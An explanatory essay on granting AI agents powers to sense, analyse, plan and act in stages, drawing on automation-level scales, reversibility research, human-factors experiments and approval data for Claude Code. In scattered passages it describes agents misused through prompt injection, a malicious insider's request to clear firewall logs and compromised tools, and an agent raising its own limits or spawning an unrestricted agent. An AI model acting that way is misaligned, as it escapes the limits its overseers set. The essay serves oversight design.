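# Granting AI agents the powers to sense, plan and act in stages

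## What are the separate powers of an agent, and what does granting them in stages mean?

In engineering and computer science, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings, works out what that information means, chooses what to do and does it. Examples include an insulin pump coupled to a glucose sensor, an aircraft's autopilot, and a program built on a language model that reads and replies to a company's incoming mail. The owner of such a system can grant it some of these powers without the others. The owner can let it take measurements but not interpret them, or let it recommend an action while a person decides whether to carry it out.

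An agent's powers are usually divided into four. Sensing is taking in data about the world. Analysis turns the data into estimates, classifications or predictions. Planning is choosing what to do and in what order, and action is changing something outside the agent. Granting these powers in stages means authorising one, seeing how the system performs with it, and only then deciding whether to grant another. Promotion means granting a further power, and demotion means withdrawing one. In practice, a staged grant differs from a launch because someone makes each of these decisions separately and can reverse it.

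### The ten-level scale

Engineers had a vocabulary for sharing work between people and computers long before language models existed. Much of it goes back to Sheridan and Verplank, who in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, their mechanical arms and their sensors. They judged a fully autonomous undersea robot to be beyond the technology of the day, as Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues recount in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), and looked for ways to get part of the benefit while a human supervisor handed out tasks and watched. Their answer included a scale of ten levels. In the condensed form that most later authors use, it runs roughly like this:

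1. The computer gives no help; the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer cuts the list to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always reports to the person.
8. The computer acts, and reports only if the person asks.
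9. The computer acts, and reports only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

A scale like this is useful for setting limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) included a version in its 2003 human factors design standard, with the rule that for tasks of greater uncertainty and risk, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred alternative (level 4).

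The original table's title restricted the ten levels to "a single elemental decisive step", so level 10 meant full automation of one decision, not of a vehicle or a factory. Problems arise when people use the levels to measure how autonomous a whole system is. Sheridan later expressed some surprise at how seriously people had taken them.

Between levels 2 and 4 of the scale, the computer gets better at offering options. At levels 5 and 6 the change is in who approves the action, and from 7 to 9 only what the person hears about afterwards changes. Johnson and colleagues object that this mixes reasoning, decisions and actions in one column, and also mixes the work itself with the communication around it. The scale also leaves out sensing, because it starts once there are options to list and doesn't cover where the data behind them came from.

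The order of the levels is also questionable. A level 3 computer, which cuts the list of options to a few, may have more influence over the outcome than a level 5 computer, which carries out an approved choice, if the person has no other way of learning what was on the list. Johnson and colleagues also consider a machine at about level 6, which picks an action and warns the person in time to stop it. One could call it semi-autonomous because six is near the middle of ten, fully autonomous because it can do the whole task without help, or not autonomous at all because it acts only at a person's direction. All three descriptions are defensible, so knowing a machine's level is little help in deciding how autonomous it is.

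In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) criticizes the use of a single scale from human control to computer automation because it implies that any increase in one reduces the other. He prefers to put them on separate axes. An airbag has high automation and low human control because nobody has time to intervene, while playing the piano involves high human control and low automation. He argues that designers of most complex systems should aim for high levels of both, as with a surgical robot that lets a surgeon make finer incisions than an unaided hand could.

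### Four functions in place of one scale

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine might take over into four functions: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. These correspond to sensing, analysis, planning and action. Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system can automate different functions to different degrees.

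A system can then be described by a profile of four settings. A car's satellite navigation automatically senses its position and computes travel times. It also chooses a route, though the driver can ignore it, and it cannot steer the car. This device would rate a 4 on the ten-level scale, but that single number would not show that half of its work involves no person. To choose the settings, Parasuraman and colleagues first consider the effect on the human operator's performance, which many experiments have studied, and then factors such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action.

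The four stages only partly satisfied the critics of the ten levels. Shneiderman thinks the stages still imply that full automation is the goal. Johnson and colleagues say that listing functions leaves out how people and machines depend on one another, because automating one part of a job changes the rest. Both objections seem fair when the model is used to design a team, but they are weaker when it is used to decide what to authorise, because then it only has to identify powers that an owner could grant or refuse separately. The point about dependence still applies, since an organisation that lets a machine plan creates the new job of approving plans, and somebody must have the time and knowledge to do it.

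Of the four powers, sensing and analysis have the weakest line between them. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) concede in *Separating Capability from Permission* that the boundary between perception and reasoning is "blurred". Their example is a car that detects an object, estimates its speed and path, and works out whether a collision is likely. Seeing turns into reasoning somewhere in that sequence, but at no obvious step. The FAA's standard defines "information automation" to cover both acquiring and integrating information, and has separate rules for decision aids and for control automation. The FAA also advises that where people have practised a set of actions until it runs as one unit, designers should automate the whole unit or leave it manual, because automating only part of it brings no gain and may make performance worse.

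For a software agent, sensing is permission to read files, messages, web pages and the outputs of other programs. Analysis is inference from that material, such as a judgement that an invoice looks like a duplicate. Planning produces a list of steps. A language model acts through tool calls, which are requests that other software carry out an operation, but not every tool call is an action. Searching a mailbox and sending a message from it are both tool calls, but the search only reads, while the message changes something outside the agent and may be impossible to recall. Permission to "use the email tool" therefore grants both sensing and action, perhaps unintentionally. To grant powers in stages, an owner has to sort the operations by their effects and permit them separately.

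### Capability, authority and autonomy

So far, "power" has meant both capability, which is what a system is technically able to do, and authority, which is what it is permitted to do, whatever its capability. Autonomy is how far it may use its authority without a person's involvement. A newly hired accountant may be able to approve a large payment but still need a signature for it.

Several published schemes for software agents run these together. Zheng and colleagues, all six of them at the oil company ExxonMobil, built theirs to keep capability apart from permission. It has two five-step scales, one for each:

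| Level | Capability: what the system can do | Permission: what it may do | The person's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perceives, or reasons in a simple way, when called | Performs one bounded task each time a person calls it | "Hands on" |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help with decisions | Advises; people carry everything out | "Instructions on" |
| 3 | Reasons, plans and calls tools to finish a defined task | Carries out multi-step work under supervision | "Eyes on" |
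| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits; nobody approves single steps | "Mind on" |
| 5 | Runs, monitors and adapts whole operations | Acts within set policies, without routine supervision | "Mind off" |

The C levels rate capability, and the A levels rate allowed autonomy. Reviewers first assess a system's C level, which limits how high its A level can be. They then decide whether the risk at a proposed A level is acceptable, given the possible damage, whether anyone could undo it and who would be accountable for it. If the risk is too high, they lower the A level, to A1 if necessary. If the system is too risky even for A1, they send it back for redesign. They assess a system made of several agents as a whole. In one ExxonMobil system, each agent is rated C3, but the combination is rated C4 because the agents together can pursue a goal through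 several stages.

That system looks for gaps in drilling sensor data, finds the cause and starts a "backfill" job to supply the missing data. ExxonMobil runs it at A3, so a person approves the consequential steps. The company also holds another system one level down. This one helps engineers get through about 20,000 unstructured field reports a year, and it can plan and call tools (C3) but may only advise (A2). Zheng and colleagues give two main reasons for this limit. Nobody can check the system's conclusions against an independent record, and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well. An organisation can move a system from A2 to A3, or back, without reassessing its capability.

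Both cases come from the company that designed the scheme, and Zheng and colleagues leave a wider evaluation to future work. They call the system's data repairs reversible, but they also warn that an ungoverned backfill job can silently lower data quality, and people can't reverse an error in practice until they notice it.

The permission scale also combines authority and autonomy. Moving from A2 to A3 gives an agent the power to act, while moving from A3 to A4 only removes the need for people to approve each step. The single scale makes these two decisions look alike, although an organisation may need quite different evidence for each.

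### A dosing agent at a water works

To illustrate the differences, suppose a water works wants an agent to manage its chemical dosing. The works adds a coagulant to make fine dirt clump together, then chlorine to kill microbes and an alkali to correct the acidity. Pumps deliver each chemical at a rate the operators set. Too little chlorine leaves live microbes in the supply, and a large overdose of any of the three chemicals could make the water unfit to drink.

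An agent that can only sense collects readings of flow, cloudiness, acidity and chlorine from instruments around the works and shows them on one screen with the laboratory results and the maintenance log. It does not interpret them. Getting a fresh reading may mean opening a sampling valve or flushing an instrument, which is strictly speaking an action, so a careful manager would name the valve in the permission.

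Once the agent can also analyse data, it can estimate how much chlorine will be left when the water reaches the furthest tap, forecast cloudy water from rain upstream, or flag a probe whose readings have drifted from the laboratory's, but it still does not propose a dose.

With three powers, the agent can recommend a plan, such as raising the chlorine dose from 0.8 to 1.0 milligrams per litre at six in the morning, holding it there for four hours and then testing again. An operator reads the recommendation and decides whether to enter the new setting. In ExxonMobil's terms this is A2, the same arrangement as for the field reports. The operator has the final say, but if the agent shows only its preferred dose, the operator doesn't see the alternatives it discarded.

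An agent with all four powers sends the new setting to the pump itself. Someone still has to choose its level of autonomy, and the old ten-level scale is useful again here because the decision is now a single step, as Sheridan and Verplank had in mind. The agent might wait for approval of every change (level 5), give the operator ten minutes to object (level 6), or change the dose and report it afterwards (level 7).

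The choice is narrower for dosing because nobody can take the chlorine back out of water that people have drunk. Zheng and colleagues' example of an irreversible action is a control command to an industrial chemical process, and their A3 requires either a person's approval for such actions or some other means of limiting the harm. To let the agent adjust doses overnight without waking anyone, the works would have to rely on something like a pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose.

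## Why is sensing usually granted before acting, and when is that order wrong?

Most published schemes for software agents would have the water works follow the order in that example, from watching to advising to acting. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a permission scale much like ExxonMobil's, except that the lowest level only lets an agent observe and the highest lets it hand part of its authority to other agents. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) has a similar sequence and adds that an agent should move up only after it has been shown to be reliable.

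### The case for sensing first

A mistake in a report does no harm until someone acts on it. Suppose the dosing agent reports a chlorine level far below the true one because a probe has drifted. If the agent can only report, an operator may notice that the laboratory sample shows a higher level and send for a technician. If it controls the pump, it raises the dose, and the first sign of trouble may be a customer's complaint about the taste. Zheng and colleagues say they keep their field-report system advisory partly so that a reviewer can catch a flawed recommendation before anyone acts on it. They also concede that advice "can indirectly degrade human decisions", so the protection depends on how well the reviewer checks.

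It isn't safe to assume that a person who reviews a computer's advice will catch its mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which student volunteers did cockpit tasks with a computer's help. When the computer gave deliberately false prompts, the students' error rate was about 65%, even though the flight instruments contradicted the prompts. The rate may differ for airline pilots.

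Another argument for the usual order is that the early stages produce evidence for the later ones. While the agent only recommends doses, operators still set them, and the works can compare each recommendation with what the operator did and how the water turned out, without putting customers at risk. However, when an operator overrides a recommendation, nobody learns what the recommended dose would have done to the water. The works also can't see how the agent handles the results of its own earlier doses. Some evidence can be gathered only by letting the agent act, which is a reason to start with small actions rather than wait at the advisory stage for certainty.

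Finally, even a skilled planner can't reliably calculate a dose from a faulty probe's readings, so it makes sense to check the probes first. This is a good argument for *testing* the sensors first, but a weaker one for granting broad access to data first, because a planner that needs four probes gains nothing from seeing the customers' billing records.

### What a mistake costs at each stage

A rough calculation helps to compare the stages:

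expected loss per day = decisions per day × error rate × share of errors not intercepted × loss per error

Suppose the agent makes 200 dosing decisions a day (about one every seven minutes), 1% of them are wrong, and each wrong one costs $500. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real water works.

| Arrangement (illustrative) | Calculation | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts and nobody checks | 200 × 0.01 × 1 × $500 | $1,000 |
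| The agent advises and operators catch 80% of errors | 200 × 0.01 × 0.2 × $500 | $200 |
| The agent acts, nobody checks, and the works can undo 90% of the damage | 200 × 0.01 × 1 × $50 | $100 |

The first two rows support the usual order, because holding the agent at the advisory stage saves $800 a day. But the third arrangement costs even less, with no one checking the agent, so being able to undo damage can matter more than the stage. On these assumptions, advice costs less than unchecked action only if the share of errors that people catch is greater than the share of damage that the works can undo. If the operators missed 65% of the errors, as the students' result suggests they might, advice would cost $650 a day. The formula also leaves out the time operators spend checking, which would be more than three hours a day at one minute per recommendation.

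Whether an agent should act alone can differ from one pump to the next. Coagulant goes in early, and the water then spends some hours in tanks and filters, so a treatment works that spots a bad dose may be able to discard that water. Chlorine goes in later, which leaves less time to catch a mistake. A manager could reasonably let the agent control the coagulant dose alone but only advise on chlorine.

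### How much can an agent undo?

For software agents, 90% is often too optimistic. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the operations that an agent can call into five classes, each with a suggested policy:

| Class | What recovery involves | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside has changed | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
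| R2, compensable | A further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if someone recorded that state in full, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. Because of the last condition, an agent can't exactly undo an action that discloses information. It can delete a message it has posted in public, but people who read it still know what it said.

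Waghmare and Sufi labelled 333 of 536 tools as having no effect. Of the other 203, they labelled 115 as irreversible and only 31 as restorable. These labels are drafts made with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were more pessimistic. The counts also don't show how often agents use each tool. An agent that edits private files all day might well be able to undo 90% of its mistakes, but an agent that mostly sends email could not.

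Even an edit to a private file can be hard to undo. In one test, an agent edited a file, a colleague then changed a different paragraph, and the researchers restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This removed the agent's mistake but also erased the colleague's work. A more careful procedure merged the versions and kept the colleague's paragraph, but if both edits touched the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created also destroyed a row that someone had added later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a simple comparison with the starting state would have counted this as a success.

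In the file tests, the same edit was easy or hard to undo depending on what a colleague did next. This conflicts with *Revisable by Design* (2026), which gives each task a "reversibility ratio" between 0 and 1 and treats it as a property of the task's tools, known before work begins. A ratio fixed in advance can be a useful estimate, but an owner shouldn't rely on it when other people are working on the same material.

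The time it takes to detect and reverse a mistake also matters. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes that every autonomous act by an agent must be reversible in under five minutes, by a method chosen beforehand. But the five minutes start only when someone detects the problem, and by then a whole night's badly dosed water may have left the works. The 90% in the calculation therefore assumes quick detection, and the works would need a limit on detection time too.

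### What the average hides

An expected loss of $1,000 a day could mean two $500 mistakes every day, or ten years without a mistake followed by one that costs $3.65 million. A plant could budget for the small daily losses, but the single large mistake might bankrupt it or poison a town.

The average also doesn't show whether errors occur together. If each of the 200 decisions had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, ten or more errors on the same day would happen about once in 70 years. But decisions that rely on the same probe aren't independent. Suppose the probe works for 99 days, then fails on the hundredth and makes every dose that day wrong. The error rate is still 1% and the average loss is still $1,000 a day, but the whole $100,000 loss falls on one day.

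The true loss would probably be higher. One low dose of chlorine may have no noticeable effect, but a full day of low doses can make people ill, so 200 errors in a row do more than 200 times the harm of one. The operator may also catch fewer than 80% of them, because 200 consistent recommendations look normal where a single odd one would stand out, especially if the operator's screen takes its figures from the same faulty probe.

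### Finer rules than "sense first"

Because "action" covers so many things, engineers and security agencies also use finer rules about which actions to allow first.

One option is to grant an agent the power to stop a process before the power to start it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a 2026 guide written with five other cyber security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends that agents stop by default when uncertain and refer the matter to a person. This works only if stopping is safe. At a water plant, an agent that stops the chlorine pump while the water keeps flowing sends live microbes to people's taps. The plant's manager would have to specify what "stop" means, perhaps closing the outlet and supplying the town from stored water, and how long that water will last.

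Reversible actions should also come before irreversible ones, but their severity still needs to be judged. Waghmare and Sufi point out that an action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it. If a hospital's water is cut off for an hour, the supply can be restored, but patients may be harmed in the meantime.

Narrow powers should come before broad ones. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), set out the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access it needs for its job. In an example from the agencies' guide, a company lets an agent write anywhere on its computers so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions cover both. A narrow grant at the water works might let the agent adjust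 one pump, between 0.8 and 1.0 milligrams per litre, for one night. This limits the worst case, which a low average loss can't do. The limit has to be in the pump or its controller, not just in the agent's instructions.

The last rule is that no agent may widen its own authority. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges and have designers or operators decide which actions need human approval. Without this rule, the others offer little protection, because an agent limited to a maximum dose could raise the maximum. It could also start a second agent with no maximum, so it makes sense to put delegation at the top of the scale, above acting alone.

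An agent's authority can also grow without the agent doing anything. In another of the guide's examples, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and never reviews the permissions again. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and so gains the power to change contracts and approve payments. An owner who wants to keep a grant narrow therefore has to review it periodically.

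### Where the usual order fails

A household thermostat acts without planning. It compares the temperature with a setting and turns the heating on or off. People let it do this without first testing its recommendations for a year, because its action is narrow and easy to reverse, and a fault usually means a cold evening. A pump that doses at a fixed rate acts without sensing.

Automatic emergency braking is a harder case, because braking hard can cause a crash if another car is close behind. Manufacturers nevertheless let cars brake by themselves long before they let them choose a route and drive it. A driver warned half a second before impact has no time to consider a recommendation and can intercept almost no errors, so the advisory stage offers almost none of its usual protection.

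The thermostat and the brake both sense something before they act, which is consistent with sensing before acting within a single task. But they also show that a machine doesn't need all of its sensing, then all of its analysis and planning, before it may do anything. An agent should be able to measure chlorine before it doses it, but it doesn't need to be able to plan next year's maintenance first.

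Sensing can also do harm without any action. Reading a file can harm the people it describes, even though the file stays the same. *Revisable by Design* leaves out this harm when it holds that an action which doesn't change the outside world never needs undoing. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors give the example of a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it only needs those of the person asking. They also warn that an agent's pooled data and passwords attract attackers. A scheme that makes "observe only" the lowest level would rank an agent that can read every mailbox in a company below a thermostat, although the agent could do far more damage. Reading also exposes the agent to prompt injection, which is text that it mistakes for instructions.

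Some operations that look like reading also send information out. To fetch a web page, an agent sends an address to whoever runs the site, and the address can contain private data. Waghmare and Sufi looked at 29 recorded attacks on an agent in which they could identify the harmful action. A rule that required approval for changes but not for reads would have paused 18 of them. A rule that also treated outgoing requests as irreversible once the agent had read data would have paused all 29, and would have required nine more approvals over 1,209 harmless runs. The entire difference came from treating web page requests as possible leaks. This was a replay of old recordings from one language model, so it doesn't show how many attacks the rule would stop in use, but it is a good reason not to exempt every read from approval.

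Analysis alone can be misused. Suppose the water works gives an agent hourly readings from household meters to look for leaks. The agent could also use them to list the houses that have been empty since Friday. The agent can't act on that list, but a burglar who obtained it could. An owner may therefore need to limit the questions an agent can answer as well as the data it can read.

### The cost of withholding a power

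So far the calculation includes only the harm from granting a power, but withholding a useful power also has a cost. Suppose the river turns cloudy at night, when nobody is on shift to approve a new dose, and an agent that could act alone would save the works some money each day. In the illustrative figures, unchecked action costs $800 a day more than advice. If the agent would save more than that, limiting it to advice costs more than letting it act. If the works can undo 90% of the damage, letting it act costs less even without the saving.

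The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and standards mature. This is sensible when waiting sacrifices only money and the possible harm from acting is permanent, but less convincing when waiting would lead to deaths. If carmakers had held back automatic emergency braking until cars could plan whole journeys, people would have died in crashes that the brakes could have prevented, and those deaths would have been as irreversible as any caused by a faulty brake.

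Owners are likely to underestimate the harm done by waiting to let an agent act, because it's harder to see. If an agent sets a wrong dose, the works will have an incident to investigate, with a time and a cause. But when a wrong dose goes uncorrected because the agent lacks permission to change it, the records will probably show only poor river conditions that night. An owner who compares incident reports will therefore tend to favour waiting, even when it does more harm.

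Giving the agent a narrow power early can avoid some of that harm without giving it general control of dosing. The works might let the agent raise the chlorine dose at night by up to 0.1 milligrams per litre whenever two separate probes both show too little chlorine. The works could grant this power long before anyone trusted the agent to lower a dose.

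## What happens to the human operator when a machine moves from informing to deciding?

In the water works calculation, operators who reviewed the agent's advice caught 80% of its mistakes. In practice, that share depends on what the agent leaves for them to do. An operator who works out each dose has to look at the readings, while one who only approves doses can skip them and may eventually forget how to set a dose unaided. Carmakers face a similar problem when a self-driving car asks its driver to take over.

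### Eighteen experiments

In 2014 a group of psychologists published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 18 experiments on this question. Three of them later defended it against critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020). "DOA" stands for degree of automation. The lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, is that more automation improves performance while the machine works but makes it worse when the machine fails.

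Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation on the same job. The researchers ranked the degrees within each experiment, with fully manual work at zero. A system ranked higher if it automated a later stage of the four-function model, so one that recommends a treatment ranks above one that makes a diagnosis. It also ranked higher if it did more of the work within a stage, so a display that shows a pilot only the most threatening aircraft ranks above one that shows all nearby aircraft. These rules can't rank a system that does a lot of analysis against one that makes a few decisions, but none of the 18 experiments compared such a pair.

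The researchers then ranked the results, treating differences that weren't statistically significant as ties, and used Kendall's tau to measure how well this ranking agreed with the ranking by degree of automation. Tau is +1 if the result always rises with the degree of automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship.

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau | How far they agreed |
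|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | Most found an improvement |
| Performance by hand after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | Five found a decline |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | It fell in six and rose in two |
| Situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing) | 11 | −0.29 | It fell in five and rose in two |

The improvement in routine performance is the best supported of these results. The workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The method uses ranks, so it can't show how large the effects are. For example, an experiment in which people took one second longer to recover could score the same as one in which they crashed the aircraft.

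Six experiments compared automation of sensing or analysis with automation that also chose or carried out actions. More automation went with better routine performance (tau = +0.68) but worse performance after a breakdown (tau = −0.90). The researchers concluded that the harm is most likely when a machine moves from analysing to deciding. They reasoned that people remember their own choices better than choices someone else makes for them, so an operator who stops choosing actions loses track of the system.

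### A failing life-support system

In one of those six experiments, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to look after the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. The system ran by itself until a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve or a broken sensor. The student then had to identify the fault, order the right repair and control the affected equipment by hand for the minute the repair took.

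The researchers divided the students into four groups of 14:

- The first group had no aid.
- The second had an aid that diagnosed the fault.
- The third had an aid that also listed the necessary actions, which the student then carried out.
- The fourth had an aid that did all of this and carried out the actions itself once the student had confirmed the diagnosis and plan.

Each student worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. Nobody had an aid in the first or last block. In the three blocks between, the aids diagnosed all six faults correctly, but they misdiagnosed a seventh fault added at the end of the fourth block. The researchers had warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses. The students could see the readings they needed with a mouse click.

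The aids helped when they were right. Students with an aid diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with 91% for the group without one. All three aided groups received the same diagnosis, but students whose aid did the repairs took 21 seconds to approve a repair, while the other two groups took 28 seconds to order one. The faster group checked less, and on the hardest faults its members tended to skip the tests that required operating the equipment.

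When the aid was wrong, 18 of the 42 aided students followed it, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly. Students over-relied on the aid even when it only gave them a diagnosis. Six of those students accepted the error, compared with seven who received recommendations and five whose aid did the repairs. These differences are too small to mean much.

Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading needed to tell that the diagnosis was wrong. They spent no longer on those readings than when the aid was right, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the eleven had looked at the numbers without taking them in. Anyone reviewing a record of which screens they opened would have concluded that they had checked properly.

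In the last block, all the students worked without an aid again. Those who had done the repairs themselves kept the oxygen steadier than they had at the start, while those whose aid had done the repairs did slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues describe this as weak evidence of lost skill, and found no similar loss in diagnosis.

### Deciding or acting?

The −0.90 in the meta-analysis depends heavily on that last result. Only two of the six experiments measured how people managed after losing the aid, and both used the same simulated capsule at the same Berlin laboratory. In the one just described, students who received recommendations kept their manual skills as well as those who received only a diagnosis. The decline appeared when the aid took over the repairs. The other experiment compared an aid that only diagnosed with one that did everything, so it can't show which step caused the harm.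 The evidence on breakdowns therefore suggests that people lose skill when a machine starts acting, which is one stage later than the meta-analysis concluded.

An aid can also keep working but give bad advice, and in that case the step from informing to deciding does seem to matter. In Sarter and Schroeder's *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001), 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a display that described the icing, and nine had one that told them what to do about it. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, the pilots using them did worse than those with no aid, particularly if the display gave commands. Manzey and colleagues found no such difference among their students, perhaps because a pilot in icing has less time to work out whether a command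 makes sense.

*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes another experiment, in which volunteers steered a simulated robotic arm of the kind used in space. Some steered by hand along a guide line on the screen, while others had an autopilot that followed the line. After six trials with a correct line, the line led into a table. The autopilot group did best while the line was right and worst when it was wrong. People steering by hand did better with the guide line than without it, and a wrong line did them little harm. This is a good argument for letting the machine inform and leaving the steering to a person, but the experiment had no deciding stage, so it doesn't show what would happen if the machine gave recommendations.

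People may also stay more alert when they keep the last step. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) tested pilots working with a computer that located and identified targets. The pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they still released the weapon themselves than when the computer did everything.

### Does the effect exist in real control rooms?

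Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), point out that only four experiments used anyone else, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. They argue that results from students with a few hours' training shouldn't guide the design of a nuclear control room. They also doubt that engineers find levels of automation useful. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found them useful, and nobody said yes.

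*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports their own experiment. Licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear plant carried out realistic procedures, either by hand or with a computer that took over progressively more of the work. The crews' awareness increased as the computer did more, whereas the lumberjack effect would have reduced it. Their workload and handling of faults didn't measurably change.

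Two earlier studies had pointed the same way. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe one in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient and did no measurable harm when something failed. However, the participants were mostly engineers working alone rather than licensed crews. In the other, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something broke. The researchers expected operators to lose track of the plant, and they found 17 episodes that looked like it. After experts examined these episodes, the researchers concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent.

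In their reply to the 2019 paper, Wickens and colleagues object that the automation in the licensed crews' experiment never failed. A valve in the simulated plant stuck, but the computer guiding the crew through the procedures kept working. A test of the lumberjack effect would have required the computer itself to break down or recommend a wrong step. They also criticise the measure of awareness, for which operators judged how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With only eight crews, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference, and it didn't measure routine performance. However, the crews' ratings of how far out of the loop they felt did follow the predicted pattern.

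The objection about the valve is convincing, but the result still has some value. Operators at the water works need to notice a jammed pump while the agent is working normally, as well as bad advice from the agent. The nuclear experiment gives some reason to think that more automation doesn't necessarily make jammed pumps harder to spot. The complaint about sample size also applies to the space capsule experiment, which had only 14 students in each group.

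Jamieson and Skraaning's case also has a gap. They list the results from the four experiments that didn't use students and find little sign of harm, but for the icing experiment they list only the benefit in routine flying. Its pilots never had to carry on after losing the aid, so the meta-analysis has no result for them under breakdowns. Yet these professional pilots did worse with wrong advice than with no advice. There is therefore good reason to expect people outside the laboratory to follow a machine's mistakes, but much less evidence that their performance gets worse with each step up in automation.

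Keeping an agent at the advisory stage probably preserves the operators' manual skills, because they still do the work, but it is less reliable for catching the agent's errors.

### Approving a software agent's actions

Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, asks its user by default to approve each action. The arrangement resembles the fourth group in the capsule experiment, whose aid did the repairs once the student had confirmed them, but with far more to confirm. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If it asked for approval every two minutes, a user would see 600 requests a week. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the user would meet a harmful one about every twelve days. (Both rates are illustrative.)

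After hundreds of harmless requests, people may start to approve them without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Manzey and colleagues describe how such a habit could form. Each time an automated aid gives correct advice, the user trusts it a little more and checks it a little less, and because nothing goes wrong, the user has no reason to stop. Their second experiment, with 88 students, found that seeing the aid fail had a stronger effect than a run of good advice. A failure could therefore break the habit, but only if the user notices it, and someone who approves a harmful command without reading it may not.

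Many users stop approving individual actions. In an Anthropic study from February 2026, new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. By about 750 sessions, the figure was above 40%, Blockchain News reports.

This may be approval fatigue, but the figures aren't enough to establish that. In an account reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic describes trust building steadily and adds that some users may simply be changing a default that never suited them. Anthropic also argues that people give its models less freedom than the models can handle, though it sells agents and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion. People who reach 750 sessions probably had good experiences with the tool, so the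 average might rise even if few individuals changed their habits.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes them as stepping in when something seems unusual. They may be supervising better, by watching the whole task instead of judging one command at a time. But a user who is asked to approve each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so the percentages don't cover every way people stop the agent. An interruption can also come too late, for instance after the agent has deleted a file. Finding out which group supervises better would require counting the harmful actions each let through.

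Switching approval off, for whatever reason, moves the agent from A3 to A4 on ExxonMobil's permission scale. The user does this by changing a setting, perhaps without reviewing the agent's record. An organisation that takes staged grants seriously would decide who may change that setting and for which tasks.

Asking for approval less often could also make the approval step worth keeping. Waghmare and Sufi's policy requires no prior approval for operations that have no outside effect or that the agent can exactly undo. If 540 of the 600 weekly requests fell into these categories, the user would have 60 left to read. The remaining requests need evidence that doesn't come from the agent. For example, before approving a deletion, the user could see a list of the affected files taken directly from the file system rather than the agent's description of them.

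An air traffic control experiment described by Wickens supports this. In it, 48 people with experience of that work used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After a long run of good advice, the aid directed one aircraft into the path of another. Half of the participants had an extra display of the aircraft's altitudes, which the ordinary radar view from above doesn't show well. The first failure harmed their performance much less than it harmed the others', and the display didn't reduce the aid's benefit when its advice was right.

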